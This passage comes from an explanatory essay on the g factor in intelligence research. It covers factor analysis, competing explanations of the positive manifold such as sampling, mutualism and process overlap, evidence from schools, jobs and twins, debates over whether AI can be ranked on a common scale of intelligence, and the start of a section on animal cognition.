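| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive. Musical talent correlated less with an ear for pitch than with maths or classics. The correlations also get smaller or stay the same along each row and down each column, except that maths correlates slightly more with music than with pitch. Spearman thought this pattern arose because every subject drew on a single "General Intelligence", classics the most and music the least. He found that only very similar tasks, such as Latin grammar and Latin translation, had anything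 else in common.

He tested very few children, and his correlations with pitch came from only 22 boys. When he corrected some of his figures for measurement error, they rose above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. But the positive manifold has since appeared in much larger groups, and also outside rich countries. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* found that all 55 correlations between 11 tests were positive among 217 adults in Ecuador.

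### From correlations to a factor

Factor analysis is a method for explaining many correlations with a few underlying quantities, or factors. In the simplest case there is one factor, g, and each person's score on a test has two parts:

score = loading × g + a remainder peculiar to that test

A test's loading is its correlation with g. Suppose the remainders are uncorrelated with g and with each other. To get the correlation between two tests, we multiply each person's two scores and average over everyone. Every term that contains a remainder averages to zero, and the average of g × g is 1. The correlation between two tests is therefore the product of their loadings.

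Take four imaginary tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

| | Arithmetic (0.7) | Shape puzzles (0.6) | Memory for digits (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shape puzzles (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

Researchers see only the correlations and have to work back to the loadings. To find the loading for vocabulary, they could multiply its correlation with arithmetic by its correlation with shape puzzles, then divide by the correlation between those two tests. This gives the square of the loading, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Using memory for digits in place of shape puzzles gives the same answer.

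This suggests a way to check whether one factor is enough. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations in each split always gives 0.168 (0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42). The products for Spearman's four school subjects are similar, at 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, so a single factor fits them fairly well.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for. In the example the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average 43.5%. The other 56.5% comes from skills specific to each test and from luck. Real test batteries give similar figures. *g factor (psychometrics)*, a Wikipedia article, lists loadings for the 11 parts of a Wechsler intelligence test for adults, from 0.83 for vocabulary to 0.48 for copying symbols quickly. On average, g accounts for 48% of the variation in scores on these parts.

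An overall IQ score depends on g much more than a score on any single test does, because the peculiarities of each test partly cancel out when we add the scores. In the four-test example, g accounts for 75% of the variation in the total. Reynolds, Floyd and Niileksela (2013), in *How well is psychometric g indexed by global composites?*, estimated the figure at 82 to 83% for three popular intelligence tests.

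One factor does not explain all the correlations in the Wechsler results. Assembling jigsaws has a g loading of 0.56 and copying patterns with blocks has a loading of 0.70, so g alone would produce a correlation of 0.39 between them. The actual correlation is 0.58. For jigsaws and remembering digits, g alone would produce a correlation of 0.31, but the actual figure is only 0.14. People evidently also differ in a spatial ability that helps with jigsaws and blocks but not with digits.

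### Carroll's three levels

The American psychologist John Carroll spent years sorting out these smaller groupings. In *Human cognitive abilities* (1993), he reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results from over seventy years of research and arranged the abilities in three levels. *Giftedness* lists them:

- At the bottom are more than 70 narrow abilities.
- In the middle are eight broad abilities, including fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence (knowledge and the ability to use it), memory, visual perception and processing speed.
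- At the top is g, because people who are high in one broad ability tend to be high in the others too.

Most modern intelligence tests use some version of this scheme. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the psychologist John Horn compared Carroll's book to Mendeleev's periodic table. But Horn accepted only the broad abilities and thought g was a statistical abstraction. Carroll believed in g but admitted that it might be a "mathematical artifact".

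Others have doubts about the middle level. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalysed some of the same data with newer methods and concluded that Carroll had probably found too many broad abilities. Almost all of them added little or nothing to what g already explained.

g hardly depends on which tests researchers choose, as long as the tests are varied. A 2004 study by Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues gave the same people three different test batteries and calculated g separately from each. The three versions correlated almost perfectly. *Still just 1 g* (2008) did the same with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. These batteries included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones, but nearly all the correlations between versions of g were at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, involved a battery of just four similar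 puzzles.

### Outside the West

*Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that Carroll's data came from 19 countries, mostly in Europe or the English-speaking world. Years at similar schools might be enough to make people do consistently well or consistently badly across different tests.

Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, collected test results from 97 samples, totaling 52,340 people, in countries that were neither Western nor industrialized. The analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples. In 23 of the other 26, it produced several factors, which a second analysis reduced to one. The first factor accounted for an average of 45.9% of the variation, close to the figure for Western samples.

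Most of the tests were standard, but a few were better suited to local conditions. Fradera (2018), in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that “general intelligence” is a human universal*, mentions one that recorded how willing children were to play with unfamiliar toys after seeing someone use them. He also points out that the number of factors depends on the rule for when to stop looking, and that finding one factor in every sample does not prove it is the same factor. To show that, researchers would need to give the same people tests from different cultures, as the Dutch seamen took different batteries. Researchers also cannot use these results to compare average ability between countries, because a question that is familiar in one country may baffle people in another.

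### School, work and health

g predicts school results very well, which suggests that it is more than a knack for taking tests. In 2007, Ian Deary and colleagues reported on more than 70,000 English children who took mental tests at 11 and national exams at 16. The correlation between g at 11 and a general factor in the exam results was 0.81. Among individual subjects, g accounted for 59% of the variation in maths but only 18% in art and design. Kaufman (2012) found a similar correlation, about 0.83, between g from mental tests and a general factor in reading, writing and maths in two American samples of nearly 7,500 children and teenagers.

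These figures do not separate cause from effect, because schooling also raises test scores, and exams are tests too.

The evidence that general mental ability predicts job performance is weaker than psychologists once thought. For over twenty years they usually cited a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put the correlation between the two at 0.51. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference and gives a further revised figure of 0.23.

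The dispute is about how much to correct for the way employees are selected. If a company hires only applicants with high scores, its employees' scores will all be similar, and any link with job performance will look weaker than it would among applicants. (Height matters in basketball, but it may not predict much among professional players, who are nearly all tall.) Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. They based the size of the adjustment on studies that had tested applicants before hiring, but about 80% of studies tested people who already worked for the company. Employers had rarely chosen those people by the test in question, so the range of their scores had not narrowed nearly as much and the adjustment was too large.

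Sackett's team then gathered only studies from this century. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) covers 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Part of the correction accounts for unreliable performance ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker.

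The table uses the estimates to show how often the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen workers would also be the better worker, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Estimate | Correlation | Higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 57% |

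Several specialists reject the lower figures. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* argues that the 1998 and 2022 figures are not comparable, because the first was for moderately complex jobs and the second for jobs of every kind. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, argue that a low figure leads to paradoxes. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they support correcting for range restriction whenever researchers have the information to do it properly. In September 2025, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues again argued for using ability tests in hiring, in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

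Even the critics' figure would leave about three-quarters of the variation in job performance unexplained. In the newer estimates, structured interviews (0.42) and tests of job knowledge (0.40) predict performance better than general ability does. This somewhat supports people who emphasize specific skills, although general ability may have helped workers acquire that knowledge.

People with higher scores also tend to live longer. A 2011 review by Catherine Calvin and colleagues combined 16 studies of about 1.1 million people who had taken tests when young. Those who scored one standard deviation higher were 24% less likely to die during the follow-up period. Family background in childhood explained little of this difference, but adjusting for education reduced it by about half. People with higher scores may therefore live longer partly because they get more schooling and safer jobs.

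### Twins and genomes

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins' at 0.5, the difference of 0.3 reflects about half of the genetic influence. Doubling it gives a heritability of 0.6, meaning genetic differences account for about 60% of the variation in scores. In 2010, Claire Haworth and colleagues combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries and estimated the heritability of g at 41% at age nine, 55% at 12 and 66% at 17.

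Twin studies assume that parents and teachers do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their scores. Studies that examine DNA directly avoid this assumption, but so far they explain much less of the variation in intelligence. In 2018, a study of 269,867 people led by Jeanne Savage found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence, and a score based on its results predicted at most about 5% of the variation. Such scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between unrelated people, which suggests that they partly reflect family circumstances.

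The question of generality depends more on whether the same genes affect different abilities. In 2021, Javier de la Fuente and colleagues analysed DNA associations for seven mental tests and found that a single genetic factor accounted for about 58% of the genetic variation in them, with more specific genetic influences accounting for the rest.

Genes can also affect test scores through culture. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) note in *More than “just 1 g”?* that vocabulary and other tests of knowledge have some of the highest loadings on g, and that genetic scores tend to predict them better than they predict tests of abstract reasoning. Since vocabulary has to be learned, one explanation they discuss is that children with certain genes seek out, or receive, more opportunities to learn.

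Like comparisons of people's brain scans, twin studies would not detect a general ability to reason that everyone had to the same degree.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed the best-known alternative to g in his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*. He described seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (skill in movement), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added a naturalist intelligence, for recognizing plants, animals and other things in nature. He relied less on test scores than on evidence such as prodigies who excel at one thing and patients who lose one ability after brain damage but keep others. Teachers have found the theory very appealing.

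If the intelligences are independent, people who are good at one should be no more likely than anyone else to be good at another. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested this in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. Most of the tests that involved thinking correlated with each other and loaded substantially on g, including those for linguistic, spatial, logical-mathematical, naturalist and interpersonal intelligence. The tests of movement and self-knowledge were much more weakly related to g, as was one of the two musical tests.

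Gardner replied that the tests relied too heavily on language and logic to measure the other intelligences properly. That may be true of some of them, since a written test is a poor way to assess how well someone understands other people. But the theory is difficult to test without a standard set of measures that Gardner accepts. His critics can also accept everything he says about brain damage, because two abilities can rely on different parts of the brain and still correlate, just as people with strong arms tend to have strong legs.

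Recognizing faces is a good test of how far g extends, because this ability is more likely than most to have its own machinery in the brain. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* (Walker, Palermo and Gignac, 2025) gave 253 adults four tests with faces and four ordinary mental tests. The correlation between g and a general skill with faces was 0.48, so g accounted for about 23% of the differences in that skill. The correlation between g and memory for faces was only 0.31. Skill with faces is therefore largely, but not completely, separate from g.

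### How people use g in the argument about AI

Kelly maintains that minds are bundles of abilities with no common scale, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. The blogger Scott Alexander used the positive manifold against arguments of this sort in 2023. He pointed out that scores on the maths and verbal sections of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at about 0.72. He compared intelligence to physical strength, another loose concept that covers many feats. People who can lift more also tend to throw further, so it makes sense to call one person stronger than another without believing in a single substance called strength. He thinks we can talk about machines becoming more intelligent in the same everyday sense.

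This is a good answer to the claim that a bundle of abilities cannot have a common scale, at least when comparing people. It is less certain that the scale extends to machines. Nearly all people have the same senses, a working memory and a language, while AI systems can lack any of these. One reply to Alexander was that a language model of the time could have passed a difficult written exam on football but could not have kicked a ball. His defenders answered that the amount of computation and training data might be the equivalent of g for machines, because increasing them had improved performance on many tasks at once.

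The positive manifold is also little evidence for or against LeCun's claim that human intelligence is narrow in range. Factor analysis works on differences between people, and there are none to analyse on a task that nobody can do. If an intelligence test included a puzzle about packing four-dimensional blocks and nobody could solve it, the test's designer would remove it.

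## What produces the g factor, and whether it is a general ability

Factor analysis can summarize a person's scores on many tests with a single number, g, but it does not explain why the tests correlate. One ability might affect performance on all of them. The same correlations could also arise because tests use overlapping sets of small skills, because abilities help each other develop, or because many tests require some of the same processes for controlling attention.

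| Explanation | Why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Every test depends on it | A single property of the brain or mind that accounts for most of g |
| Sampling | Tests use overlapping selections from a large pool of small, independent elements | Tests with more elements in common correlate more, though few elements or none are common to all tests |
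| Mutualism | Abilities that start out unrelated help each other to grow | Gains in one ability lead to later gains in others, and correlations increase during childhood |
| Process overlap | Many tests need some of the same processes for controlling attention | Several separate attention processes, each important for many tests but none for all |

### One general ability

Spearman thought g came from a kind of mental energy that people can apply to any task. Later psychologists looked for something easier to measure, such as processing speed, working memory capacity or brain size.

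If one of these properties caused g, it should account for most of the differences in g between people. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) accepts that such properties matter a great deal, but points out that psychologists have not agreed on any of them as the single cause. Brain size, for example, correlates at about 0.4 with intelligence in adults, so it accounts for only about 16% of the differences. Somebody may still find a better candidate, but the failure to find one after a century of searching is a reason to take the other explanations seriously.

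### Many small elements

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, argued from 1916 that test scores could show Spearman's pattern without any general ability. He began by generating scores with dice. Later he supposed that the mind contains a great many "bonds" and that each test uses some of them. These bonds might be inherited genes, pieces of information, practised skills or habits of thought.

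The four imaginary tests from the previous section show how this works. Suppose there are 10,000 elements, and that being strong in one makes a person no more likely to be strong in another. A test score is the sum of a person's strengths in the elements that the test uses. Vocabulary uses a random 64% of the elements, arithmetic 49%, shape puzzles 36% and memory for digits 25%.

Two tests correlate only because of the elements they share. If all the elements vary equally between people, the correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two tests' totals. Vocabulary uses 6,400 elements and arithmetic uses 4,900. On average, arithmetic will use 49% of vocabulary's elements, so the two tests will share 3,136. The square root of 6,400 × 4,900 is 5,600, so the expected correlation is 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56.

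| Pair of tests | Elements used by each | Shared elements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, arithmetic | 6,400 and 4,900 | 3,136 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary, shape puzzles | 6,400 and 3,600 | 2,304 | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary, memory for digits | 6,400 and 2,500 | 1,600 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic, shape puzzles | 4,900 and 3,600 | 1,764 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic, memory for digits | 4,900 and 2,500 | 1,225 | 0.35 |
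| Shape puzzles, memory for digits | 3,600 and 2,500 | 900 | 0.30 |

More generally, if two tests use shares p and q of the pool, their expected correlation is √(pq). A single ability produced the same six correlations when the tests had loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which are the square roots of the shares. A researcher with only the correlations could not tell which model generated them.

Yet the sampling model has no ability that every task requires. All four tests share only about 282 of the 10,000 elements. If 11 tests each used a random half of the pool, every pair would correlate at about 0.5, but all 11 would share only about five elements.

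This model also fits the finding that different batteries yield nearly the same g, which would happen if each had enough varied tests to cover most of the pool of elements. The heritability of g doesn't rule the model out. If genes influence the individual elements, they also influence any sum of them, and tests that share elements will share genetic influences.

In *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's model after decades of neglect. A follow-up paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, shows how to fit the model to real test scores and concludes that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, even though the two imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

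*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking beyond correlations to distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's theory. If g were the only lasting influence on scores, then once luck was averaged out, a person's score on one test would determine their scores on all the others. Thomson's model allows far more varied score profiles. But Spearman also believed that each test requires some skill of its own, which would produce varied profiles too, so this comparison might not separate the two theories in practice.

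### Has Thomson removed g or cut it into pieces?

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that an element that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. Thomson also had to assume that vocabulary uses more of these elements than memory for digits does, and this assumption plays the same role as a g loading.

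The arithmetic partly supports Tredoux. If we add up each person's strengths in all 10,000 elements, vocabulary has a correlation of 0.8 with the total, the same as its loading on g. So in Thomson's model, g is the total. But two people with equal totals could be strong in very different elements, and neither would have a single capacity that they used for everything. Thomson declined to specify what the elements were, so we cannot tell from his model whether they resemble modules.

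Tredoux's other main objection is that the model only adds up contributions. The steps in a hard problem depend on each other, so a mind solving one needs some way to divide up the work and combine the results. Thomson did not explain how the elements could do this.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who both believed in a general ability, raised three further problems, which van der Maas and colleagues summarize.

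- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few elements.
- Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to need much the same elements, but scores on the two correlate only modestly. Searching a picture and searching one's memory seem quite different, but scores on them correlate highly.
- Brain damage sometimes removes one ability and leaves the rest intact. If each test used a random selection of elements, losing some of them should lower scores on nearly everything.

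The first two problems depend on guesses about which elements a test uses. The third is more serious, because some patients, such as P.S., cannot recognize faces but can recognize objects. Random sampling also cannot explain why scores on jigsaws and block patterns correlate much more than g alone would predict. If people's abilities overlap, they must overlap in a more orderly way than Thomson supposed.

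### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, mutualism, based on mathematics that biologists use to study ecosystems. Suppose a survey found that lakes with better water also had more plants and more kinds of fish. Biologists could extract a general factor from these measurements without believing that a single substance makes lakes good. Plants, fish and water quality affect each other, which could be enough to explain the correlations.

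Mental abilities may affect each other in the same way. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies allow the child to use short-term memory more efficiently. The model describes the growth of each ability with this equation:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i / K_i, with the sum running over every other ability j

- x_i is the person's current level of ability i, and dx_i/dt is how fast that level is changing.
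- a_i is the ability's growth rate.
- K_i is the level the ability would reach without help from the others. It depends on biological limits, such as the size of the brain systems involved.
- M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i to grow.

The part before the plus sign makes an ability grow quickly at first and then level off at K_i. The part after it adds the growth that comes from other abilities. Growth stops when the whole expression equals zero, at x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus what the others contribute.

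Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and each M_ij was 0.05. A typical ability, helped by the other 15, levelled off at 12 (3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12). The researchers compared this with two simulations in which the abilities did not help each other.

| Limits on a person's different abilities | Do abilities help each other? | Correlations between abilities | Factors found |
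|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No | About 0 | None |
| Correlated at 0.5, as if they had a common cause | No | About 0.5 | One |
| Unrelated | Yes | About 0.5 | One |

Factor analysis gives similar results for the last two simulations, but only one of them contains a common cause. In the mutualism simulation, raising a person's limit for memory from 3 to 4 raises their memory score by 1.14 and each of the other 15 abilities by 0.19. Another person might reach the same overall score because of a high limit for language, so no single biological property would explain both people's scores.

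Van der Maas and colleagues also reproduced something like Carroll's hierarchy. In their model, abilities helped others in the same group more (0.08) than those in different groups (0.02), which produced four group factors that correlated with each other. Abilities still correlated positively when up to a fifth of the links between them were harmful, as they might be if learning chess took time away from learning something else.

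Mutualism can be consistent with the evidence that training rarely improves unrelated abilities. In this simulation, when a higher limit raises one ability, each of the others rises by only a sixth as much. Children who trained their working memory gained 0.44 standard deviations on other memory tasks, so we would expect gains of about 0.07 in other abilities, and only if the training raised the limit and the effects had time to spread. Sala and Gobet's estimate from the fairest comparisons was 0.05. A trial would need roughly 3,000 people in each group to distinguish a true effect of 0.07 from zero.

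### Testing mutualism over time

If mutualism is right that abilities start out unrelated and become linked as they grow, correlations between them should be weak in infancy and then increase. The psychologist Nancy Bayley reported in 1949 that children's test scores in their first three years had almost no relation to their scores at 18. That fits mutualism, but tests for infants also measure very different things from tests for adults, so the result is consistent with other theories too.

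The evidence from older children is less favourable to mutualism. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children who took tests of maths, reading, science, working memory and task switching. Loadings on g stayed about the same as the children grew, while most loadings on more specific factors increased. Mutualism could still be right if most of the linking happens before children are old enough for such tests, or if the links are stronger within school subjects than between them.

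A more direct test is whether people who are good at one thing later improve more at another. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and on completing visual patterns, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. They compared three models of how the scores changed.

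- In the g model, a single ability grows and raises both scores.
- In investment theory, which the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed, people use their reasoning to acquire knowledge, so reasoning helps vocabulary but not the reverse.
- In mutualism, each helps the other.

The mutualism model fitted the data far better than the other two. People with larger vocabularies improved more on the pattern tasks, and people who were better at the pattern tasks gained more vocabulary.

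Kimmo Sorjonen and others have disputed this result since 2023. Adjusting for people's starting scores does not remove the luck in them, a problem that also affects some estimates of how education changes IQ. If a common cause affects both abilities, a teenager whose reasoning score is low for her vocabulary was probably a little unlucky on the reasoning test. Her score would tend to return to its usual level on a later test, and the analysis would count that rise as an effect of her vocabulary.

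*Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (Sorjonen, Melin and Melin, 2026) makes a similar criticism of a newer study. Ren and colleagues had tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that learning to connect pieces of information and reasoning about new problems strengthen each other. Sorjonen's team simulated data with the same correlations and analysed them in five ways. Only the original method suggested that either ability increased the other. Two analyses that reversed the time order suggested that each ability reduced the other, and another showed no effect. A model with no direct effects between the abilities also fitted the data very well.

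Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, registered their plan in advance and tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart. Better reasoning at the start did not significantly predict larger gains in knowledge. This is evidence against investment theory and against half of Kievit's result, though a sample of this size could miss a small effect. The pupils' reasoning and their enjoyment of thinking each predicted growth in the other, which resembles mutualism, but between an ability and a motive rather than between two abilities.

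These studies don't rule out mutualism, but they give it little support. An experiment would provide better evidence than more tests of the same children over time, because researchers could improve one ability and see whether others improved too.

### Shared control of attention

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016, a version of Thomson's idea in which the overlap between tests is not random. According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a test question usually requires some processes specific to its content, such as words or shapes, and some executive processes, which control attention. Executive processes include keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and holding back a habitual response. Tests of every kind draw on them, but no single process is necessary for every question.

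The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. For a puzzle that needs executive and spatial processes, the chance of solving it is

P(correct) = P(executive part) × P(spatial part)

The probability of passing each part is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). To calculate s, we subtract the part's difficulty from the person's ability for each process involved, then add the differences. The full model also multiplies each difference by a number for how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. Someone who is one unit above the difficulty on one spatial process and one unit below it on another has s = 0, and so a 50% chance of passing the spatial part, because strength in one process makes up for weakness in the other.

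Spatial strength cannot make up for poor control of attention. A person with a 30% chance of succeeding on the executive part of a spatial puzzle will solve at most 30% of such puzzles, even with perfect spatial ability. The same weakness limits performance on verbal and numerical problems, so it lowers scores across the whole battery and makes the tests correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. Tests with similar content also share specific processes, which explains why scores on jigsaws and block patterns correlate especially strongly.

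On this account, g is a result of the correlations between tests, not their cause. Kovacs and Conway make the same claim about IQ in *What Is IQ?*, where they treat it as an index of several abilities. If g were the cause, test scores would correlate for the same reason that thermometers in a room agree, which is that they all respond to one temperature. Instead, g is like a cost-of-living index, which rises when rents and food prices rise but does not cause them to rise. Thomson also compared factors to a cost-of-living index.

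Process overlap theory fits the brain evidence better than random sampling does, because the multiple-demand network works on many kinds of content while other regions are more specialized. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports an experiment that also supports the theory. People did worse at solving difficult visual patterns when they also had to do something that occupied their executive control, but not when they only had to hold sounds or images in memory. Still, someone who believes in a single general ability could say that this ability is executive control.

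The two theories disagree about whether executive control is one thing or several. In *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed*, Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024) used tasks such as reporting which way an arrow points while the arrows around it point the other way. From response times and errors, they estimated how quickly each person took in the information needed for a decision, both on these tasks and on very simple ones that require almost no control of attention. The executive tasks had nothing in common beyond a general speed that the simple tasks also measured.

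That is some evidence against process overlap theory and for the view that g is mainly speed. But Conway and colleagues had already argued that standard attention tasks measure differences between people poorly, because psychologists designed them to study effects that nearly everyone shows. They also admit that they have not specified what the executive processes are or how they relate to each other. Until they do, the theory will be hard to disprove.

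### Differences between people and the design they share

Finding a single cause of g would explain why some people score higher than others, but not necessarily how anyone solves a problem. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that a factor found by comparing people need not correspond to anything inside each person. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, trace confusion about this distinction to an old division in psychology between researchers who study mental mechanisms and those who study individual differences.

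A g factor could appear even if the mind had no general ability. Some toolbox manufacturers use better steel than others, so a box with a good saw will usually have a good chisel and screwdriver too. Someone who tested hundreds of boxes would find a strong general factor, even though each tool does only one job. Similarly, good nutrition or healthy neurons could improve many separate mental modules and produce a g factor, even if the modules had nothing else in common.

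Comparing people would not reveal a general-purpose mechanism that everyone had to the same degree, so such a mechanism could exist without a g factor. A g factor could also exist without a general-purpose mechanism, so it does not refute the claim that the mind is modular.

Recent studies of children suggest that this gap between people and processes is real. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which children took mental tests repeatedly. In one study of children aged 6 to 13, the pattern of differences between the children was very stable over three yearly rounds of testing. But the children who improved on many tests in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another study, children aged 5 to 7 had 30 sessions of attention training. Their abilities were much less closely linked within each child over time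 than across children.

If a single ability drove all of a child's mental growth, the child's scores should tend to rise together. The weaker correlations within each child suggest that different abilities develop partly independently. However, a child's scores also vary from day to day for reasons such as tiredness and guessing, which makes changes harder to measure than stable differences and could partly explain why these correlations are weaker.

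### Physical fitness and the choice of tests

Chollet raises a separate objection that applies even if g comes from a single ability in each person. Intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, and psychologists judge them by how well they predict things people value, such as success at school. A factor that emerges from such tests might apply to everything people do and still be useless for most other problems.

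He compares g with physical fitness. To measure fitness, we might ask people to sprint 100 metres, run a marathon, swim, do sit-ups and throw a basketball. The results would probably all correlate. Some would form clusters, perhaps because good lungs help with several of the events, and experts would argue about how many clusters there were. Above the clusters we would find a physical g factor, which would match what people usually mean by being fit.

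Chollet thinks a high g is evidence of ability only within the range that mental tests cover. He compares these tests to a battery of physical fitness tests, which doesn't include flying or breathing under water because everyone would score zero. A high score on that battery shows that a person is very fit, but not that they could cope with every physical task.

Scott Alexander used physical strength to argue that a collection of abilities can have a common scale. Chollet's comparison is compatible with this, because a scale can usefully rank people without covering every possible task. A forum essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, makes the same distinction and calls g "a misnomer", because g refers to correlations between human abilities and not to success in every domain. For a related reason, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*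 (2023), which found a general factor in language models' test scores, avoids calling that factor artificial general intelligence.

But the objection does not show that human ability is narrow. If tests leave out every task people cannot do, they provide no evidence about how many such tasks there are. Chollet needs other evidence, such as people's difficulty with very long calculations, to support his view that people are highly specialized.

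### General enough for practical purposes

The best reply to Chollet is that few practical questions concern every conceivable task. An employer wants to know whether someone can learn a new job, and a teacher wants to know whether a pupil will cope with a new subject. If one cause affects performance on nearly all the tasks people do, it makes sense to call it general, even if it doesn't extend to tasks people never do.

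People also do far more kinds of tasks than evolution prepared them for. A commenter on the forum essay asks how people could specialize in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution had produced specialized intelligence for any of them. Tredoux makes a similar point about algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. He thinks people can do algebraic topology because problems that look different can often be turned into the same problem, which would also explain why tests of vocabulary and abstract patterns both depend heavily on g.

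This reply is more convincing for school maths than for art or performance at work, because g predicts maths results much better.

The reply also assumes that there is a general cause, and the four explanations differ on whether one exists. Spearman's mental energy would be a general cause. Process overlap theory replaces it with several executive processes, which are domain-general because they work on words, numbers and shapes alike, even though none is necessary for every task. If mutualism is right, every ability could be domain-specific. People would then be able to do a wide range of things because they have many abilities that help each other, much as Cosmides and Tooby think people can do so because they have many instincts.

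## Comparing humans with other animals

Human intelligence tests leave out anything people cannot do. Tests given to several species partly avoid this problem, and researchers can also use them to check Kelly's claim that nobody can rank minds on a single scale.

### Kelly's argument against a ladder

In his essay on The Technium, Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to an outdated ladder of evolution, on which fish led up to reptiles, mammals and finally humans. Evolution branches, and every living species is at the tip of a branch. Bacteria, cockroaches and people all come from lines of reproduction unbroken for three billion years, so Kelly considers them equally evolved. He concludes that there is no ladder of intelligence either.

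This doesn't follow, because clams and cheetahs are equally evolved too, but cheetahs run faster. Kelly's better argument is that each species is good at different things, so any overall ranking depends on how much weight each skill gets. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that this matters for AI because intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless we can rank intelligences.

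A species could lose to a specialist at every task and still be able to learn more kinds of task than any of those specialists, just as a decathlete can lose to a specialist in each of ten events. Kelly allows that animals might have some general intelligence. He says there is no way to measure it, but several researchers have tried.

### Squirrels and nutcrackers

Kelly's claim that squirrels remember thousands of acorns for years goes well beyond the research. Some squirrels bury up to 3,000 nuts in a season, according to Popular Science's *How squirrels actually find all their buried nuts*, but that doesn't show they remember each one.

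Grey squirrels remember where they buried their nuts, though biologists used to assume they found them by smell. In *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, Jacobs and Liman (1991) had eight tame squirrels each bury about ten hazelnuts in an outdoor enclosure. The researchers then dug up the nuts and put fresh ones in the same places, and in an equal number of places that other squirrels had chosen. Up to 12 days later, the squirrels dug up more nuts from their own sites than from the others, even when another squirrel's nut was closer. But they always found some of the other squirrels' nuts too, so they also used smell.

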